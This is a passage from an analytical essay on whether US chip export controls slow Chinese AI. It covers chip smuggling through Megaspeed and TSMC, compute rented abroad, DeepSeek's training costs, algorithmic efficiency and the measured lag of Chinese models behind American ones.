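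The dispute also affects the national estimates. The 50,000 chips make up well over a third of the processing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, although its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. A newer allegation would raise the total. Grunewald cites a report, based on two unnamed sources, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody has established how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought.

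Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after Nvidia decided to stop selling to it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Megaspeed had also been buying from a server maker, Aivres, so Nvidia could have ended its own sales without cutting off Megaspeed's supply.

### Chips TSMC made for Huawei

American rules barred Huawei from using TSMC's advanced manufacturing and barred all Chinese companies from having TSMC make powerful AI chips for them. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had probably made its processor. Huawei got the chips by ordering them through other Chinese design firms, according to the semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis.

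Heim thought TSMC should have noticed. The processor measured about 600 square millimetres, far larger than a smartphone chip, and foundries work closely with designers throughout a project. He suspected TSMC's compliance lawyers weren't talking to its engineers.

The number of chips Huawei received from TSMC is uncertain. TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025), a written summary of a July 2025 interview, gives Miller's estimate as several million, but it paraphrases him, so the figure may not be exactly what he said. ChinaTalk puts Huawei's output at about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so the total is about 1.9 million dies, including some made by SMIC. Huawei could have received several million from TSMC only if it lost many in packaging or still had a large stock.

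SemiAnalysis described a smaller leak of "thousands" of wafers and thought SMIC had made more of the processors. A wafer has room for about 90 processors of this size, so even 10,000 wafers would yield at most 900,000. But the American Enterprise Institute later found that most of Huawei's 2025 chips contained TSMC processors, which suggests that SemiAnalysis underestimated TSMC's share.

Washington closed more of this route in November 2026. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, including China. TSMC can no longer clear a Chinese design by checking its technical features. Two people told Reuters that TSMC responded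 by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect, two years after the Huawei discovery.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them. Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Grunewald describes this arrangement as generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster reports that the government now makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of some earlier rentals.

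ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). The author started with known projects, mainly a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, then added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The author calls this the most uncertain part of the calculation. The estimate is at least compatible with the size of the market, since *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide.

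The ChinaTalk article expresses doubt that Chinese companies can use this compute for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data back and forth. This objection seems weak, because training depends mainly on fast connections between the chips, and the chips in a Johor cluster are close together even if the engineers are in Beijing. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

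Washington can cut off rented compute more easily than smuggled chips, because it can order a data centre to stop serving a customer but can't recover servers that have already reached China.

### How much of the gap the leaks close

The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates to compare these sources of compute. The last column compares each one with the roughly 17 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies don't use.

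| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Share of China's total | Compared with the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 32% | 5% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 6% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 100% | 16% |

Smuggled and rented chips therefore supply about half of China's compute. The rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China, and would have about 14 times as much if China lacked access to them. Even at the top of ChinaTalk's range, 4.8 million H100-equivalents for China, the rest of the world would have three times as much.

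These ratios overstate America's lead, because other countries also own some of the remaining chips. They also barely reflect memory or how well companies can maintain smuggled chips without Nvidia's help. Still, the total has some support from a separate ChinaTalk estimate, which was based on the compute needed to train and run Chinese models and also came to about 2.8 million.

Epoch AI attributes a larger share of China's compute to smuggling, about a third, mainly because it excludes rented chips and estimates that more chips were smuggled. But it calculates that its median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, is only about 3 per cent of the world's compute, comparable to what one American company, xAI, had at the time.

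The table counts Huawei's Ascend chips as Chinese even when TSMC made the processors, so it overstates how much of China's compute comes from its own factories. The Ascend chips total about 700,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of China's total. SMIC made some of them, so TSMC's contribution must be smaller than that.

The comparison broadly supports Heim, who argued that leaks matter less than the total quantity of chips. He said that smuggling continues, but getting chips in large volumes is much harder. A country with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, which leaves its companies with less revenue to buy chips for the next model.

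### Whether enforcement can keep up

Miller sees the TSMC case as a failure of enforcement and intelligence. When Schneider asked on ChinaTalk why a private company had discovered it before American spies, Miller said the United States had historically struggled to collect intelligence on economic and technological issues. According to TBPN Digest, he was surprised by the scale, because people had expected smuggling to involve thousands of chips at most, and he warned that broad rules without serious enforcement could be worse than no rules.

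The Megaspeed case fits his diagnosis. American officials began investigating the company in 2024 but didn't blacklist it until late 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed* that four departments had wanted it listed for months, but the Commerce Department controlled the decision. The New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The department says it acted "strictly by the book".

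The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, shows why Mueller expects the controls to keep spreading. It would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips, which would help officials find smuggled ones. But Heim pointed out that officials also need to know who is using a chip and what for. A location check on a server in Malaysia would not reveal that its user was in Beijing.

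The November rule goes further by making data centres responsible for knowing who their customers are. They need a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power that scores more than 12 million points on the government's index. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. The rule also raises the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. The controls began with chip sales and now reach foreign data centres, their customers and their governments, as Mueller would expect. Miller noticed the same tendency in 2024, when he told ChinaTalk that new regulations seemed intended to secure the long-term dominance of American and allied infrastructure, which made some people uncomfortable.

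The controls may still work even if some restricted chips reach China. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and clusters of that size use so much power that they are hard to hide. A limit of 760 H100s does not affect most small customers but still covers the most important projects.

Companies can still look for ways around the rule. It exempts the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media, and a company such as ByteDance could try to use the same chips for language models. Ownership can also be hard to trace. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identifies two Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States. The first real test will come on February 17, 2027, when data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must have a licence.

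## Whether better algorithms make up for fewer chips

A sixfold disadvantage in compute matters less if Chinese developers can get more out of each chip. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, has improved quickly for years, and border controls can't stop better algorithms from spreading. Many critics of the export controls think DeepSeek proved in January 2025 that better algorithms can make up for fewer chips.

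### What R1 cost

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within a week, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024.

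Investors had heard that DeepSeek trained its model for less than $6 million. Nvidia's share price depended on developers needing ever more chips, so a strong model that needed few looked like bad news for the company. It also looked like bad news for the export controls, because China might already have all the chips it needed.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gave $5.576 million as the cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of computing on H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It left out earlier research and experiments with other designs. Based on the run times in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's own training took roughly another 147,000 hours, which would add about $300,000 at the same price.

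Other estimates are far higher. According to CSIS, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. On the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire mentioned private speculation of around $500 million. DeepSeek's figure covers one training run, while SemiAnalysis's covers all the servers, which DeepSeek could use for many other projects. The servers matter more for judging export controls, because DeepSeek needed them for the experiments that made the final run cost so little.

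DeepSeek did save computing time in that run. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster, and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This suited the H800, whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules, so the controls may have led DeepSeek to some of its savings.

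*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the reported cost of V3 against standard formulas. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip hours for a model like V3, close to DeepSeek's figure. The cost is therefore believable, but V3 still followed the scaling laws. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms and model designs improve about threefold a year, and argues that cheaper models were to be expected, although it was a surprise that one came from China.

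### Miller's answer

A few weeks before R1's release, Miller told ChinaTalk that engineers would find ways to use whatever compute they had. But he saw no reason to expect algorithms to improve as steadily as chips had, and said he would "remain agnostic about where we're heading".

He also raised two facts that didn't fit well with the view that China was short of chips. AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States, and Chinese technology companies other than ByteDance hadn't increased their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. Miller wondered whether these companies doubted demand for their products, feared that a chatbot would say something sensitive about Xi Jinping, or were still cautious after the regulatory crackdown of 2019–2020. Schneider added that Chinese investors had less money for speculative projects. If Miller and Schneider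 were right, more chips alone would not have produced an American-style boom.

A year after R1, Miller was much surer, writing in Tufts University's *What We’ve Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* that "all the evidence suggests that better AI still requires more chips". He argued that reasoning models use a lot of compute to answer questions, and that developers were adding reasoning on top of ever larger training runs. He took Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as proof that those larger runs still produced better models. He also cited the roughly $340 billion that big American cloud companies had invested in 2025, and an OpenRouter study that found closed models had kept about 75 per cent of usage since DeepSeek's launch.

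The two new models are his best evidence, although better methods may explain some of their improvement. The investment shows only what companies expected. Market share also reflects habit, trust and reliability, and OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market.

Miller found his most striking evidence in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the paper on a later DeepSeek model. DeepSeek wrote that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". Miller attributed at least part of the gap to "lower training FLOPs" (FLOPs are calculations), which he presented as a quotation and explained as fewer chips. DeepSeek actually wrote "fewer total training FLOPs", and only to explain why V3.2 has less world knowledge than leading closed models.

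DeepSeek gives three reasons for the wider gap: a design that handles long texts inefficiently, too little compute in the last stage of training, and weakness at carrying out tasks as agents. So the paper supports Miller's view that compute matters. But DeepSeek was comparing open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and it described the lack of compute as a matter of "resource allocation", which need not mean a shortage of chips.

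### Who gains from a better method

More efficient algorithms also help the country with more chips. Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin explain in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that developers can use them either to reproduce an old result with less compute or to get a better result with the same compute. Suppose a new method halves the calculations a model needs. A company with 10,000 chips can then do what used to take 20,000, and a company with 100,000 can do what used to take 200,000, so the larger company still has a tenfold advantage.

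According to CSIS, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI companies spend such savings on training smarter models. DeepSeek did the same. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. The amount of computation in training grows roughly with the product of the two numbers, so V4-Pro needed about three times as much as V3.

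More chips may also help a company discover better methods. Heim told ChinaTalk that breakthroughs in efficiency often come from large experiments. He and Lin reject the idea that scarcity makes companies more inventive. If it did, they argue, start-ups with little compute would be leading the field. DeepSeek's success doesn't refute this, because DeepSeek had a large stock of A100s. Scarcity could still lead a well-equipped company to find useful ways to save compute, even if the company makes fewer discoveries overall.

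All of this assumes that extra capability remains worth having. If most customers need only a fairly good model, better algorithms will eventually let both countries supply one, and having more chips will matter mainly because it lets a country serve more customers.

### How long a rival needs to catch up

A simple calculation illustrates how a budget gap becomes a delay. Suppose the leading company has just achieved some result, and a rival has only 1/k of its budget. If the cost of that result falls by a factor of f each year, the rival can afford it once the cost has fallen by a factor of k. This takes

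t = ln k / ln f years.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 0.9 years behind. It would stay that far behind as long as the rate and the budget ratio held, because the leader would keep improving too.

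The delay depends heavily on f, and 13 is probably too high for training because it is based on the price of running models that reach a certain score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also measures running costs and finds that they fall five- to tenfold a year, which makes the delay 1.0 to 1.4 years. Lin and Heim write that the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months. That makes f about 2.8 and the delay 2.2 years. With a sixfold disadvantage instead of a tenfold one, the delay would be between 0.7 years (f = 13) and 1.7 years (f = 2.8).

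The formula assumes that the rival learns about each new method as soon as the leader does. Secrecy would lengthen the delay. Heim said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped publishing many details of their models, though people could still pick up valuable ideas at parties in San Francisco. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, which American companies can then use on more chips.

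Miller asked whether algorithmic improvements were like recipes that anyone can copy, or whether they depended on experience that nobody writes down. He didn't know. Heim thought unwritten experience probably mattered less in AI than in chipmaking, because AI is a much younger field.

A rival can also catch up faster than the formula predicts by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek, for example, trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used their output to train V3.2, which was only marginally weaker than the specialists. A company copying a foreign rival would probably gain less, because it would have less control over the stronger model and might see only its final answers.

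Stealing a trained model would be quicker still. Training one may take tens of thousands of chips, but Heim pointed out that the result is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. Anyone who stole that file could skip the training, though they would still need chips to run the model for many users.

### The measured gap

Most estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This comparison is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published another in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI models, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

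| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Reasoning, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 3–6 months | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
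| December 2026 | General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Raschka |

Miller's January 2026 verdict has held up in one respect, since American models are ahead on every measure in the table, but their lead hasn't clearly grown. AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. Raschka's latest figure is the same as Epoch AI's from October 2025.

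These lags are also much shorter than the compute gap suggests. In the formula, a four-month lag means the rival has between 40 and 70 per cent of the leader's budget, depending on f. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about a sixth as much compute available as the rest of the world. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that he was surprised closed models hadn't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers had.

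One explanation is that Chinese developers put more of their compute into a few important models, while American companies spread theirs over many models and customers. Copying may also help. Well-known benchmarks may also overstate how capable Chinese models are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* supports this explanation, finding that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Lambert likewise finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

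### Whether a few months matter

Sebastian Mallaby, who supported the controls in 2022, told McGuire on the CFR podcast that a lag of three or six months "doesn't matter". He thought the time companies take to build AI into their work could make a bigger difference. McGuire replied that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be too large for faster adoption to overcome, and that the controls would hurt China more as leading models came to need more chips. So far the benchmarks give little support to McGuire's forecast, though the controls may still have stopped China from catching up.

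How much a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI compares the average gap in early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That difference would matter a great deal to someone looking for flaws in software, but much less to someone drafting emails. If AI spreads through the economy over many years, as Miller expects, a company four months behind can still compete for most customers.

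The British think tank Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. It gives three reasons: smuggling undermines the controls, better algorithms reduce the need for compute, and a country's success depends increasingly on how quickly it puts AI to use. It cites DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as evidence that Chinese developers are adapting to the controls.

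The evidence since R1 supports Chatham House's claim that the controls haven't stopped China from building strong models. Its case that chips matter little is less convincing, because DeepSeek trained V3 on powerful H800s and used far more computation for V4. Chatham House also concedes that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and two of its own proposals, compute thresholds and checks on who uses cloud services, would work only if compute remained important. Its disagreement with Miller is therefore about how much governments can achieve by controlling chips alone.

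### Building a model and serving it

Chinese companies seem to have more trouble serving their models than building them. DeepSeek said in April 2026 that it couldn't offer V4-Pro to most customers because it lacked the chips, according to a CFR article by McGuire and two colleagues, excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). It was short of chips even though V4-Pro, when working with a million tokens of text, needs only 27 per cent of the calculations per token that V3.2 did and 10 per cent of the memory for keeping track of earlier text.

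Benchmarks can hide this problem because a model may score well by using more compute for each answer. A special version of V3.2 got almost the same rating as Gemini 3 Pro in competitive programming, 2701 against 2708, but it generated 77,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 22,000. The two models' tokens don't cost the same, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the difference in cost. Still, a company with few chips can generate long answers more easily for a test than for millions of users.

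Managers of Chinese AI companies have complained about the chip shortage for years. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An executive at Tencent's cloud business suggested in 2025 that the shortage could slow AI adoption, as Miller reported in AI Frontiers. The gap in computing capacity is also large. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

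We can no longer learn much from the low rental prices that Miller noticed in 2024, because the price of an H200 server in China tripled in the year to October 2026. To explain the reports of idle chips, he suggested that the controls may have convinced officials that AI chips were important, and that state-owned companies may then have bought chips they couldn't use well, though he called the evidence for this weak. If he is right, China could have had idle chips in badly run data centres while DeepSeek had too few.

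The controls are only part of the reason for DeepSeek's shortage. American companies were also short of chips in the spring of 2026, and The Economist, also excerpted by Chip Briefing, reported that the price of renting an H100 had risen by about 30 per cent since November. Not all Chinese companies have trouble reaching foreign users, either. ByteDance's chatbot Dola, for example, ranked above Google's Gemini in Apple's British app store.

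Open-weight models also let Chinese developers reach users without supplying the compute. A bank in Brazil, for example, can download a DeepSeek model and run it on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. Miller rightly points out that someone still has to pay for the computing, but the customer can do that, and can use American chips. China's chip shortage then costs DeepSeek revenue but doesn't stop its models from spreading, even if export controls keep Chinese hardware out of foreign data centres. Lambert expects companies to use open models more and more for repetitive tasks.
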